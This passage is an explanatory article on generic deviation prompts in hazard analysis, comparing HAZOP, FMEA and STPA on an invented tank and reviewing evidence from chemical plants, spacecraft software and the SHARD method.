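# Generic deviation prompts in hazard analysis, and whether they can anticipate new AI failures

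## How generic prompts are used to find hazards nobody has listed

In hazard analysis, safety engineers try to work out how a system could cause harm before anything goes wrong. They can find dangers that somebody has already met by comparing each new design with a list of past accidents. To find others, they use generic prompts, which are short abstract words such as "no", "more", "too late" or "other than". They apply each word to every part of the system, asking what it would mean there and whether the result could hurt anyone.

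A generic prompt such as "reverse" relies on the team to supply the knowledge that a checklist item already contains. The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is one method built on such prompts. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a worked example for an imaginary kerosene refinery, in which the team considers "reverse flow" at a condenser with a vent for releasing gas. After a shutdown, the equipment cools and draws air in through the vent, and at the next start-up that air can form an explosive mixture with the kerosene vapour. The team recommends considering a nitrogen purge. Identifying this hazard didn't require a record of a similar accident, but it did require knowing how gases behave when they cool.

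In practice the two approaches overlap. The department follows its basic list of prompts with longer lists, which include entries close to checklist items, such as "earthing" and "noise". It also suggests that teams consider past incidents at similar plants.

### The terms, and a tank to try them on

One invented plant can illustrate all the terms and all three of the main methods. A pump lifts a water-based cleaning fluid from a store through a pipe into the bottom of a straight-sided tank 5 metres high. A gauge at the bottom of the tank measures the pressure of the liquid above it and converts this into a level. A controller starts the pump when the level falls to 1 metre and stops it at 4 metres. The pump raises the level by 25 centimetres a minute, so if it fails to stop at 4 metres, the tank fills in another four minutes and then overflows.

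The *design intent* of a part is what its designers want it to do. The pipe's design intent is to carry cleaning fluid from the store to the tank at the stated rate while the pump runs. A *deviation* is any difference between the part's actual behaviour and its design intent. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm or loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Fluid on the floor is a hazard because it may cause great harm in a building with people and live cables, even if it would cause none in an empty building.

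That definition of a hazard follows the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which uses it to separate what designers control from what they do not. For instance, engineers can keep radioactive material inside a power station, but they cannot control the wind. The New South Wales department has a narrower definition, under which a hazard is a deviation that could cause damage, injury or other loss. Under this definition, a system that does exactly what its designers intended cannot be hazardous.

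The last term, *system model*, means the drawing, component list or control diagram to which the analysts apply their prompts. A HAZOP team usually works from a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. The team applies the prompts only to what the model shows, so if a pipe is missing from the diagram, no one asks what would happen if the flow in it reversed.

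### HAZOP: guidewords applied to a drawing

The chemical industry developed HAZOP. A team of about five to eight people, with an experienced chair who is independent of the operator, reviews the plant drawing one section at a time. The designer explains what the section is for. The chair then picks a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and pairs it with each *guideword* on a list. For each pairing, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would result, which safeguards exist and whether the design should change.

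The basic list has seven guidewords. The last column of the table applies each to the pipe that fills the tank.

| Guideword | Meaning | In the filling pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intent fails completely | The pump runs and nothing arrives |
| More | Quantitative increase | A larger replacement pump doubles the flow and halves the four minutes |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | A half-blocked pipe fills the tank more slowly than its users drain it |
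| As well as | The intent succeeds, with something added | Air comes in with the fluid |
| Part of | Only some of the intent succeeds | The fluid arrives without its rust inhibitor |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intent | The pump stops and fluid runs back into the store |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Ethanol arrives in place of cleaning fluid |

"As well as" is easy to confuse with "more", and the department's table lists both as a quantitative increase. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a guide on the University of Auckland's website, defines "as well as" as a "qualitative increase", which fits the department's examples (impurities, an extra phase) better. The same guide notes that one guideword can produce several deviations, so "more reaction" may mean a faster reaction or a larger quantity of product. For systems in which timing matters, *Hazard analysis of human-robot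 interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives four more guidewords, adapted from the international standard for HAZOP: "early" and "late", which refer to clock time, and "before" and "after", which refer to the order of events.

The ethanol entry shows how much work a team has to do after the chair reads out the word. The pressure at the bottom of a tank depends on the liquid's depth multiplied by its density, and ethanol is about 0.79 times as dense as water. A gauge calibrated for a water-based fluid will therefore show 4 metres only when the ethanol is about 5.06 metres deep (4 ÷ 0.79), but the tank is only 5 metres high. The ethanol overflows when the gauge shows 3.95 metres, and the controller never stops the pump, even though the pump, gauge and controller all work as designed.

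More ordinary causes lead to the same overflow. In the department's imaginary refinery, the team considers "high level" in a vessel that collects the refined product and names faults in the pump, the level controller and a valve as possible causes. It recommends a high-level alarm that does not depend on the level controller. Such an alarm would also help with the ethanol if it detects the liquid's surface rather than relying on a second pressure gauge of the same type.

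### FMEA: failures applied to a parts list

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. For each one, analysts list the ways it can fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The prompts are general failure modes that an analyst applies to each part: fails to start, fails to stop, sticks, leaks, breaks. The department's record sheet names the component at the top and has columns for the remaining items, shown here for the tank's gauge.

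| Failure mode | Detection method | Equipment affected, and effects | Response of safety systems | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks at 3 metres during filling | None until fluid reaches the floor | Tank: the controller keeps the pump running and the tank overflows after 8 minutes | None fitted | Add a high-level switch independent of the gauge |

Worksheets differ between organisations. *FMEA Construction*, a manual page from the software vendor PTC, describes a severity ranking, which analysts use to decide which failures to address first, and a column for recommended design changes. A variant called FMECA adds a formal criticality analysis and is still in use. NASA's *GSFC-HDBK-8004* (2024) sets out a consistent way to perform it for Goddard Space Flight Center missions.

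A HAZOP team has to find a believable cause for "more level" before it considers the consequences. In an FMEA, as the New South Wales Department of Planning explains, analysts assume that the gauge can stick and look at what happens next, without asking why it would stick. This protects against dropping a failure because nobody present can think of a cause. But FMEA takes failures one at a time, and the department considers it ineffective at identifying the combinations of equipment failures that lead to accidents.

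### STPA: four questions about every command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from control. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back, and then ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of *unsafe control action*:

- Not giving the command leads to a hazard. The level reaches 4 metres and the controller does not stop the pump.
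- Giving the command leads to a hazard. The controller starts the pump while a worker is inside the drained tank, cleaning it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The controller reads the gauge only once every ten minutes and stops the pump six minutes after the level has passed 4 metres.
- The command lasts too long or ends too soon. The pump runs for as long as it receives a "run" signal, and the signal continues past 4 metres.

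The last kind applies only to commands that have a duration. If the controller sends separate "start" and "stop" commands, the analysts instead record the problem as a "stop" command sent too late.

Each entry must include its context, because starting the pump is normal operation but becomes unsafe when, for example, a worker is inside. After listing the unsafe control actions, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which are causal accounts of how each one, or the hazard itself, could come about. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts these accounts into four classes according to where in the control loop things first go wrong. A tank overflow can illustrate all four. The gauge may correctly show 4 metres while the controller is in a test mode that ignores the reading. The gauge may read low because it is stuck or because the tank holds ethanol. The controller may send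 the stop command to a relay whose contacts have welded together. Or the pump may stop as commanded while a delivery tanker connected to the same pipe keeps pumping fluid in.

### What each method reaches in the tank

Some scenarios turn up whichever method the analysts choose. Others depend on the choice.

| Scenario | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks and the tank overflows | "More" level | Failure of the gauge | Missing stop command |
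| Ethanol arrives and the gauge reads low | "Other than" | No prompt, since nothing has failed | Missing stop command |
| After a normal stop, fluid runs back and contaminates the store | "Reverse" flow | No prompt, since nothing has failed | Only if the analysts have listed a contaminated store as a hazard |
| The pump starts with a worker in the tank | Only if the team stretches "other than" to cover maintenance | No prompt, since nothing has failed | Start command given in the wrong context |
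| A holding-down bolt rusts through and the full tank shifts | No direct prompt | Failure of the bolt | No prompt, since the bolt is not on the control diagram |

A HAZOP team finds the backflow, but FMEA and STPA teams can miss it. The pipe has no non-return valve to prevent backflow, so an FMEA cannot include that valve's failure. An STPA team finds the backflow only if it decided at the start that contaminating the store was something to avoid.

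The worker in the tank is the clearest case for STPA. The tank is empty, the gauge correctly shows that, and the controller does what its designers specified. The right fluid flows at the right rate in the right direction. A HAZOP team has no deviation to find unless it questions the intent or counts maintenance as a different mode of operation, which the department's comments on "other than" do allow. The bolt carries neither fluid nor commands. A HAZOP team might think of it as a cause of a broken pipe, but only an FMEA team has to list it and consider it.

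The example shows that the hazards a method finds depend a good deal on whether it starts from a list of parameters, components or commands. It doesn't measure which method finds more hazards in real use, because it was designed to make the methods give different results, and competent engineers also consider hazards that their worksheets don't prompt.

### How the work grows

The number of questions in a HAZOP is roughly the number of sections multiplied by the numbers of parameters and guidewords. If the tank's drawing has three sections (filling pipe, tank, outlet pipe) and the team considers flow, level, pressure and temperature in each, seven guidewords give 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 questions. Many, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless and take a second to dismiss. A plant with 200 sections would have 5,600 questions. At an average of three minutes each, they would take 280 hours, or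 70 half-day sessions of four hours. The New South Wales department advises keeping sessions to half a day where possible, because the work becomes tedious.

Guiochet studied a robot that helps frail patients to stand up, walk and sit down. He applied guidewords to the conditions that must hold while the robot performs a task. Standing up had nine conditions and six applicable guidewords, which makes 54 possible deviations. One of them combines "no" with the condition that the robot is in front of the patient. In that case the patient tries to stand with the robot out of position, and may fall. The robot's full description has 15 such tasks. If all of them had as many conditions, there would be 810 possible deviations, not counting those in the individual messages between patient and machine. Guiochet warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into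 too much detail.

FMEA grows more slowly as long as the analysts consider only single failures. A system with 100 failure modes needs 100 rows, but covering every pair of failures as well would add another 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950. In STPA, two commands and four kinds of unsafe control action make only eight cells, but each cell can hold any number of entries, because nobody can list all the circumstances in which an action such as starting a pump would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas keep the work manageable by starting with a coarse diagram, in which a whole flight crew may be one box, and adding detail later.

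All of this forces teams to merge sections, skip pairings that look meaningless and drop deviations whose causes seem too unlikely. They rely on experience to decide what to cut, and a scenario outside everyone's experience is probably the most likely to look far-fetched.

### Three senses of "novel"

People who recommend these methods often say the methods uncover new or unknown hazards. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, whereas engineers previously found them only in operation. Such claims can mean quite different things.

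A hazard may be *new to the analysts*. The team at the tank has never seen a pipe drain backwards, but any experienced plumber has. Prompts help here by leading the team to ask a question it would otherwise have missed. A better library or a plumber on the team would also help.

A hazard may be *new to the whole field*, so that analysts could not have learned of it from any accident report, textbook or colleague elsewhere. This is the stronger claim, and it is harder to establish because it requires some knowledge of what everyone else knew at the time. A prompt can still lead analysts to such a hazard if they understand the parts well enough to work out what an unfamiliar combination would do. If the hazard depends on a physical effect that nobody has discovered, the prompt will lead them to a question that no one can answer.

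A hazard may also lie *outside the system model*, which leaves the analyst nothing to apply the prompt to. This can happen even with a well-known hazard. Fire spreading between pieces of equipment is among the oldest dangers in industry, yet Leveson and Thomas note that a control diagram does not typically capture fire propagation or the physical distance between components. Whether a hazard is outside the model also depends on which system the analyst has modelled. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on the state's ferries move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst modelling the ferry would have had no anti-theft device to ask about, but one modelling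 the device could have asked when a car might move "other than" through theft, and might well have thought of a ferry.

### What counts as success

Whether an analysis of this kind anticipated a failure depends on three questions. The first is whether somebody wrote down the *specific scenario* before the failure occurred. A specific scenario names the part, what goes wrong with it, the circumstances and the result, in enough detail for an engineer to act on. "Ethanol arrives, the gauge reads low and the tank overflows" is specific enough, but "level too high" is not, because it covers a dozen different causes with different remedies.

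A team may identify a hazard and still fail to act on it. It may write down the ethanol scenario, judge that no supplier would ever make such a mistake, and move on. The tank then overflows even though the team used the prompts successfully to find the hazard. This is a different problem from missing the hazard, because adding more guidewords doesn't correct poor judgement about likelihood.

Engineers can't calculate the share of scenarios that a method finds unless they know how many it missed. A report that a team identified 40 hazards doesn't include that number; there may have been 45 to find, or 400. Engineers learn about missed scenarios when they happen, or when a second team studies the same system and finds things that the first did not. Both sources give only a minimum, because rare failures may take decades to appear and two teams can overlook the same scenarios.

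Years after a study, an investigator may be unable to tell from its records whether the team rejected a scenario or never considered it. The New South Wales Department of Planning accepts "reporting by exception" in most cases, which means that the minutes contain only the key findings. It also asks companies to keep a comprehensive set of the study's records, but the team may never have recorded a deviation that it discussed and dismissed.

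Finding a guideword that fits an accident after it has happened is not evidence that the method helps anyone foresee accidents. Suppose the ethanol accident happens and nobody foresaw it. An investigator could still label it "other than" or "stop command not given", because some label was bound to fit. The department claims that its guidewords lead a team to explore "every conceivable way" of departing from the design intent, and its definition of "other than" includes the word "miscellaneous". Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete". If the categories are that broad, a failure will almost certainly fit one of them whether or not the method is any help in foreseeing failures. To foresee the accident, the analysts would have had to pick out ethanol from everything else that "other than" could mean.

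A complete set of categories does not guarantee a complete set of scenarios, either. Thomas reports that every time he and others have used his newer procedure for writing loss scenarios, they have found scenarios and causes that earlier work had overlooked. He is describing his own procedure, but his report suggests that analysts missed these scenarios even though they had the four kinds of unsafe control action throughout.

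A retrospective study provides stronger evidence if the analysts do not know about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that, in some comparisons of this kind, only STPA found the cause. Those analysts could not shape a scenario to fit the event. However, somebody still chose which accident to use, and we cannot calculate a success rate from "some cases".

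## HAZOP in chemical plants: the longest record

Engineers have applied HAZOP to chemical plants for about fifty years, longer than to anything else. The method came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was building much larger plants in the 1960s and having trouble running them. Crawley (2018) recalls in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that a para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity. ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up.

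In 1964 one of ICI's divisions adapted method study, a factory management technique in which somebody challenges each step of a job, and applied it to the design of a phenol plant. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led the first trial of the full HAZOP method in 1968, on the boilers of a new olefins plant. H. G. Lawley, another ICI engineer, described the method in the journal *Chemical Engineering Progress* in 1974, and the Chemical Industries Association issued a guide to it in 1977.

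According to an ICI safety newsletter on the website of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), such questions are more practical than a checklist because engineers keep adding hazards to the list until it is too long for anyone to want to use.

The division specialised in large continuous plants and designed HAZOP to examine them in steady operation. Many of the failures described below come from using the method on plants that don't run steadily, or from ignoring the periods when a continuous plant isn't running steadily.

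### One section of a Danish plant

In 1980 the Danish company Grindsted Products built a unit to separate methanol from a urethane product by distillation. Operators heat a batch of the mixture in a kettle, the vapour rises through a column to a condenser, and the condensed liquids run into separate tanks. Escaping methanol could catch fire or explode. Analysts from Risø National Laboratory worked with the company's engineers on the design and kept count of what each method of analysis found. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) published the results in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*.

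For the HAZOP, the team divided the plant into seven "volumes", spaces where material or energy can build up. For each volume, the team went through a ready-made list of deviations, such as high pressure or reverse flow.

| Step | Condenser |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Temperature too low |
| Cause | Too much cooling |
| Consequence | The product freezes and blocks the condenser, and pressure builds up |
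| Safeguards | Cooling water that is normally warmer than the product's freezing point; a disc that bursts to relieve the pressure |
| Action | None, because the team did not consider the problem serious |

When the plant started up, the water was sometimes colder than the team had expected, and the condenser blocked more often. The team had identified this scenario in advance but misjudged how likely it was. Taylor and colleagues comment that risk analysis can identify a possible disturbance, but that its size and importance are much harder to predict.

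Other deviations did lead to changes. Methanol vapour could blow back towards the feed tank and cause a fire, so the team added a U-shaped liquid trap and an extra valve. The HAZOP took about a day of meetings and produced 12 modifications. The designers would have made about half of them anyway, but later and at greater cost.

### How much the Danish HAZOP found

The team then carried out an "action error analysis", asking what would happen if, at each of the 15 steps in the operating procedure, the operator acted too early, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object or not at all. Next, three people spent about 20 minutes with a checklist based on some 2,000 past accidents. Finally, engineers inspected the finished plant while preparing to start it. The table shows the running total after each stage, as a share of the roughly 200 significant hazards identifiable from the drawings.

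| Stage | Share found so far |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 99% |
| Accident checklist | 99.5% |
| Checks on the finished plant | 100% |

The design changes divide similarly, with 12 from the HAZOP and 23 from the action error analysis. The checks on the finished plant also found about 20 hazards that nobody could have seen on a drawing. Counting those in the total, the HAZOP found about 70 out of 220 hazards, or 32%.

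Taylor and colleagues were writing just after the plant started up, and they called their work a "Half Term Report". They state that their percentages assume all the hazards had been found by then. If another 100 hazards were still undiscovered, the HAZOP's share would fall to 22%.

The HAZOP's figure was low because the team did not have the operating procedures at that stage. A continuous plant has one normal state, but a batch plant like this one has a different normal state at each step. A valve that should be open during one step may be dangerous if it is still open during the next. Without the procedures, the team had no reason to ask about a valve left open from the previous step. The 35% is therefore the result of a HAZOP of the equipment alone.

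Most of the problems found only in the finished plant were physical details. The drain cocks on the kettle's steam jacket pointed at a nearby pipe, so hot water would hit it and splash the operator. A mixing valve was installed backwards, and several engineers had looked at it several times without noticing. The leftover residue formed a scum, so operators could not fill a drum in one go. More guidewords would not have helped with the drain cocks, because the drawings did not show which way the cocks pointed.

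The most alarming hazard was that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The engineers noticed this shortly before the plant started up, when they checked the boundary of what they had analysed. They then found in their records that they had noted the problem once before, in general terms. They had made partial fixes but never finished solving it, because the note was ambiguous and they worried that thick residue would freeze in a second valve.

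### The claim that teams find only half

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that studies over the years have commonly found that teams identified only half of the important scenarios. Some of these studies start from an incident and check whether anyone had predicted it. The abstract gives this figure without identifying the studies, the number of plants they covered, or what counted as important. The figure is therefore better treated as experienced researchers' impression of the literature than as a measurement.

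Judging a HAZOP by later accidents can also make it look worse than it was. Suppose a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards and the company deals properly with 80 of them. Of the 20 hazards that can still cause an accident, the team had found ten. If all 20 are equally likely to cause one, an investigator who looks only at accidents will conclude that the team found half of the hazards, when it found 90%. Missed hazards that have not yet caused an accident can make the HAZOP look better than it was.

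Stevens (1992) made a different comparison, between the losses implied by HAZOP studies of storage facilities and the large losses on record since 1958. This tests whether the studies get the overall size of the risk about right. They could pass while missing many scenarios if they overestimated the risk from others.

### Why teams miss scenarios

*How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse* (Pasman and Rogers, 2016) summarises a critique of HAZOP that Paul Baybutt published in 2015, based on his own experience. Baybutt argues that a team can go wrong at almost every stage. It may misstate the design intent, choose the wrong parameters or guidewords, overlook initiating events, or ignore an idea someone has after the discussion has moved on. People also lose focus in long studies and become complacent in repeated ones. His list shows how teams can miss hazards, but not how often each kind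 of miss happens.

The most common complaint is that teams study only normal operation. Process Improvement Institute, a firm that leads and audits HAZOPs, reports that more than 80% of the thousands of studies it has audited have this gap. It also estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation. One example is the March 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which killed about 15 people and injured 180. It happened while staff were starting up a distillation tower (Isimite and Rubini, 2016, *A Dynamic HAZOP Case Study Using the Texas City Refinery Explosion*).

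Start-up is difficult for HAZOP because temperatures, pressures and flows are all supposed to change. "More temperature" means little until someone has specified what the temperature should be at that moment. Crawley describes the same problem in the 1980s, when teams often missed hazards in batch plants because they treated them as continuous. The remedy is to ask, for each step of the procedure, what would happen if someone did it wrongly or left it out, as the Danish team did in its action error analysis.

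Working by rote is another cause. Crawley remembers chairs with only a few days' experience who read out one pairing of parameter and guideword after another and added nothing to stimulate discussion. Teams sat through pairings that made no sense, and became so used to them that they objected when a chair left one out for good reason. He warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and says the chair should then stop the session, even in the middle of a section. He recommends choosing the realistic pairings beforehand. This saves the team's energy, but someone then decides which deviations are unrealistic before the team has discussed any.

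The Danish team found that a list of common causes helped. In the equipment shared by two similar plant designs, it recorded 9 possible disturbances when it analysed the first design without a list, and 19 when it analysed the second with a printed one. The list seemed to help most towards the end of long sessions, when patience and imagination were running out. But the team had also had more practice by the second analysis, so the list may not explain the whole increase.

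Teams miss hazards at the boundaries of a study because they tend to assume that anything outside their drawing is someone else's responsibility. The Danish HAZOP stopped at the connection to an existing ground tank. The action error analysis followed the consequences past that point, and the team added a device to stop a vacuum forming in the tank. How a team divides the plant within those boundaries may matter too. Primatech, a process-safety firm, warns that teams may miss scenarios if they merge pipes and vessels into large "super nodes" to save time. It expects sensible ways of dividing a plant to give equivalent results, but says nobody has proved this empirically.

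Teams also miss combinations of failures, partly because they decide not to look for them. The Danish team's main rule was that no single equipment failure or operating error should cause a release or a similar extreme event. The team considered double failures only in some cases, such as when it thought a failure was especially likely.

Crawley gives an example of what this can leave out. Two water tanks on an offshore platform shared a vent. The flow into the upper tank had roughly doubled over five years and its level control was unreliable, so the operators had begun to rely on the overflow pipe instead. During an upset, water got into the vent and briefly sealed it. Air could not get in, and the vacuum crushed a tank.

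The investigators had rejected several explanations before they carried out a HAZOP on the drawings. One guideword then prompted a team member to work out the sequence aloud. But Crawley thinks a HAZOP before the accident would "probably not" have found this sequence. The investigators knew that a tank had collapsed and kept looking until they could explain it, whereas a design team would have had no reason to spend so long on a vent.

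### Computers that apply the guidewords

Automating HAZOP is one way to test how much fatigue and haste matter, because a computer program does not get tired. *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, by Wakeman, Chung and colleagues at Loughborough University, describes a program called AutoHAZID. It holds a network of simple links, such as "more flow into a tank raises its level", and follows them through the plant to find the possible causes and consequences of a deviation.

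Wakeman and colleagues ran AutoHAZID on a slightly simplified version of Lawley's 1974 example plant. Lawley gave about two causes for each set of consequences, while the program gave about ten, and its report was many times longer. Most of the additions were of little use. For "no flow" into one tank, Lawley listed an isolation valve closed by mistake, but the program listed every isolation valve on the line separately. It also listed a possible blockage in a pipe carrying clean liquid well above its freezing point.

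The researchers added filters that imitate what people do by merging similar faults, dropping repeats, referring back to earlier entries and checking whether a fault makes sense for the fluid. In the "no flow" example, the filters reduced 13 causes to three. Wakeman and colleagues say nothing valuable was lost. They do not report how many real hazards the program found that Lawley had missed, so the comparison is better evidence about repetition than about completeness.

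Later results varied. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that only about 10–30% of the scenarios from HAZID, a system built around AutoHAZID, were correct and useful. Other developers claim much better results, but no one has organised a trial in which the programs and human teams analyse the same plants. Pasman and Rogers also cite Trevor Kletz, one of the first ICI engineers to work on HAZOP, who warned that a team may know about dangerous conditions that no drawing shows.

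The most favourable assessment comes from J. R. Taylor, who also led the Danish risk analysis. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) looks back on more than 30 years of using such programs, including several full-scale validation studies. He found that combining them with human teams made HAZOPs significantly better and slightly more efficient, which suggests that the programs can catch things that teams overlook. But a program like AutoHAZID can only combine the relationships that somebody has given it. Elhosary (2024) reviewed newer tools that use artificial intelligence and concluded that they still lacked a comprehensive knowledge base.

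### Toulouse and Buncefield

On 21 September 2001 a few hundred tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed about 30 people. On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Nicola Paltrinieri and colleagues use both accidents as examples of "atypical" scenarios, meaning ones that ordinary hazard analysis leaves out because analysts do not expect them.

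Neither kind of accident was new. In 1921 a store of fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate exploded at Oppau in Germany and killed more than 500 people. In 1983 a petrol tank overflowed at Newark, New Jersey, and the vapour cloud exploded. Experts argued for years about what set off the Toulouse explosion, so it is harder to say exactly what an analyst there should have written down. But the analyst could have learned from earlier accidents that large stores of ammonium nitrate can explode.

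At Buncefield, the tank's gauge stuck and an independent high-level switch failed. A HAZOP team would easily identify the overflow under "more level", but would be much less likely to identify the explosion, because planners had assumed that the worst credible accident at such a depot was a large fire in spilled fuel. Pasman and Rogers have a category for scenarios that a team does not recognise but other people know about. Buncefield fits it well, because the category includes scenarios in which the team misses only the end, such as how far the accident escalates.

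Both types of accident were therefore already known elsewhere, but that knowledge was not used. Paltrinieri and colleagues developed DyPASI, a procedure for such cases. As Pasman and Rogers describe it, an algorithm searches accident databases for events that happened under conditions similar to those at the site. The analysts then arrange the results into causes, a critical event and consequences.

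For a fuel depot, such a search could have turned up Newark. It would probably have returned many less relevant accidents too, and someone would still have had to take the right one seriously. A search of past accidents also cannot find the first accident of its kind. In *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, Wu and Lind (2017) make the broader point that methods based on experience may struggle to identify hazards nobody has met before.

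The findings of a good HAZOP can also go unused. In 1984 a team studied drilling operations for the Clyde oil platform, including the degasser, a vessel that removes gas from drilling mud returning from the well. The team realised that a large influx of gas could blow out the vessel's liquid seal, so the designers made the seal deeper, using data that included the likely porosity of the rock. In 2010 gas blew out the degasser seal on the Deepwater Horizon rig and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley writes that this degasser was "off the shelf" and had no design parameters.

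In the same HAZOP, under the guideword "as well as", the team found that the pipework for diverting shallow gas could erode at its bends, and the designers simplified it. Crawley believes that both changes could have reduced the damage on Deepwater Horizon and possibly prevented the total loss of the rig. He chose the example after the disaster, so it doesn't show how often HAZOP succeeds. But the Clyde designers had changed their equipment 26 years before the disaster, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a team identifying a specific scenario before it happened elsewhere.

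### The practitioners' reply

Process Improvement Institute argues that a properly run HAZOP will find most accident scenarios and nearly all major ones. By its account, the team needs a competent leader, experts from the unit, accurate drawings and procedures, and a good understanding of the process. The team must also study start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The firm says that when a client has met these conditions well and an accident still happens, the HAZOP report contains the scenario that occurred.

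It supports this with an experiment at several sites, where two equally expert teams studied the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. The firm adds that none of the missed scenarios has caused an accident so far.

These results are encouraging, but the firm does not give the number of sites or scenarios, or explain how it decided which scenarios were major. The 5% also leaves out any scenarios that both teams overlooked. The firm sells HAZOP services, so it has an interest in reporting good results. The conditions it attaches to its claim also make the claim hard to disprove, because after almost any accident an investigator could find an outdated drawing or a missing expert. The firm says that some spectacular accidents happened because staff did not understand their site's chemical reactions, and it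 blames the management of safety information.

The Danish figures support part of the firm's argument. Once the team had examined the operating steps as well as the equipment, it had found 99% of the hazards that anyone later identified from the drawings. That is close to "nearly all", although the HAZOP alone had found only about a third. But the plant was fairly small, its equipment was well understood, and the team included the engineer who designed it. Even so, people found about 20 more hazards only when they inspected the plant itself.

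## Failure modes and guidewords for spacecraft and control software

Analysts at a chemical plant can ask what happens if a valve sticks, because valves do stick and engineers know roughly why. Software doesn't corrode, clog or wear out, and a program given the same inputs and starting state does the same thing every time. Pumfrey (1999) points out in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* that when the program itself is at fault, the cause is always a mistake in the design or the code.

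This removes the usual starting point of an FMEA, which is a list of parts and the ways each can break. Analysts can list a program's modules, but "the module breaks" is too vague to be of much use, and if they knew which line of code was wrong, they would correct it. So they start from what the software is supposed to do for the rest of the system and ask what would happen if it did that wrongly. ECSS, which writes European space standards, specifies this "functional" approach as the only one for software. In NASA's software engineering handbook, the failure modes in a software FMEA concern data and the software's actions. The analyst traces each one from its local effect to its effect on the whole system.

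### Wrong data and wrong events on spacecraft

Robyn Lutz and Robert Woodhouse used a method of this kind on critical spacecraft software for NASA in the 1990s. *Requirements analysis using forward and backward search* (Lutz and Woodhouse, 1997) applied it to the requirements, the written statements of what the software must do, which engineers can correct before anyone has built on them. The prompts were four failure modes for data and four for events, which are things the software does.

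| Data | Events |
|---|---|
| Absent: a reading or message never arrives | Halt: the program stops or crashes |
| Incorrect: the value does not match the true state of the spacecraft | Omission: an action does not happen |
| Wrong timing: the data arrive too early or too late, or are out of date | Incorrect logic: the program takes the wrong action |
| Duplicate: the same data arrive twice | Wrong timing or order: the right action happens at the wrong point |

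In a hypothetical example of how a row works, a spacecraft is turning at half a degree per second to point its antenna at Earth. A program reads the spacecraft's angle from a sensor and sends a "stop" command when the angle is right.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data item | Angle reading |
| Failure mode | Wrong timing: the reading is six seconds old |
| Local effect | The program sends "stop" six seconds late |
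| Effect on the spacecraft | It turns three degrees too far, and the antenna's narrow beam misses Earth |
| Question for the requirements | How old may a reading be, and what should the program do with an older one? |

The last entry shows why the method is useful. The analyst only has to notice that nobody has decided what the program should do with an old reading, and can do this before any code is written. Lutz and Woodhouse found ambiguous, inconsistent and missing requirements in this way.

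They then searched backward from a dangerous state or failure mode to the circumstances that could cause it, much as engineers do with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into combinations of causes. On the invented spacecraft, the analyst would ask how a reading could come to be six seconds old. The sensor might share a data link with a camera that fills the link whenever it sends pictures. In the forward search, the analyst assumed that the reading could be late, so had no reason to think about the camera.

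Using both searches, Lutz and Woodhouse identified four significant unresolved requirements issues, which involved complicated interfaces between systems and unanticipated dependencies. In these projects, an FMEA with a backward search thus found some of the interactions between working parts that FMEA is often criticized for overlooking. Supporters of STPA make the same criticism of component-based methods in general.

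Four is a small number, and these were problems in documents. We can't tell how many would have caused a failure, because an issue that engineers settle before launch can't go on to cause one. JPL, the laboratory that runs many of NASA's planetary missions, did add the method to its standard tools. Its *Software Fault Analysis Handbook* (2005) sets out a standard process for both the forward and the backward analysis, but projects don't have to follow it.

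### From "more flow" to "omission"

John McDermid, David Pumfrey and colleagues at the University of York in Britain were adapting HAZOP to software over the same period. They published a first proposal in 1994 and the results of early trials in 1995. Their method is called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design).

A HAZOP team needs a drawing that shows something flowing. In software, information flows, and many design diagrams already show it as arrows between boxes. The guidewords were harder to apply. "More flow" is clear for a pipe, but it's hard to say what more of a single angle reading would be. The York researchers took their prompts from existing research on how computers fail. They treated each transmission as a *service*, the delivery of one piece of information with a particular value at a particular time. Delivery can go wrong in five ways, shown here for the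 spacecraft's angle reading.

| Guideword | Meaning | For the angle reading |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | The sensor sends nothing |
| Commission | Information arrives when it should not | The sensor sends a reading during its own self-test |
| Early | It arrives too soon | A reading arrives before the program has finished with the last one |
| Late | It arrives too late | The reading is six seconds old |
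| Value | It is wrong | The reading is 20 degrees when the true angle is 23 |

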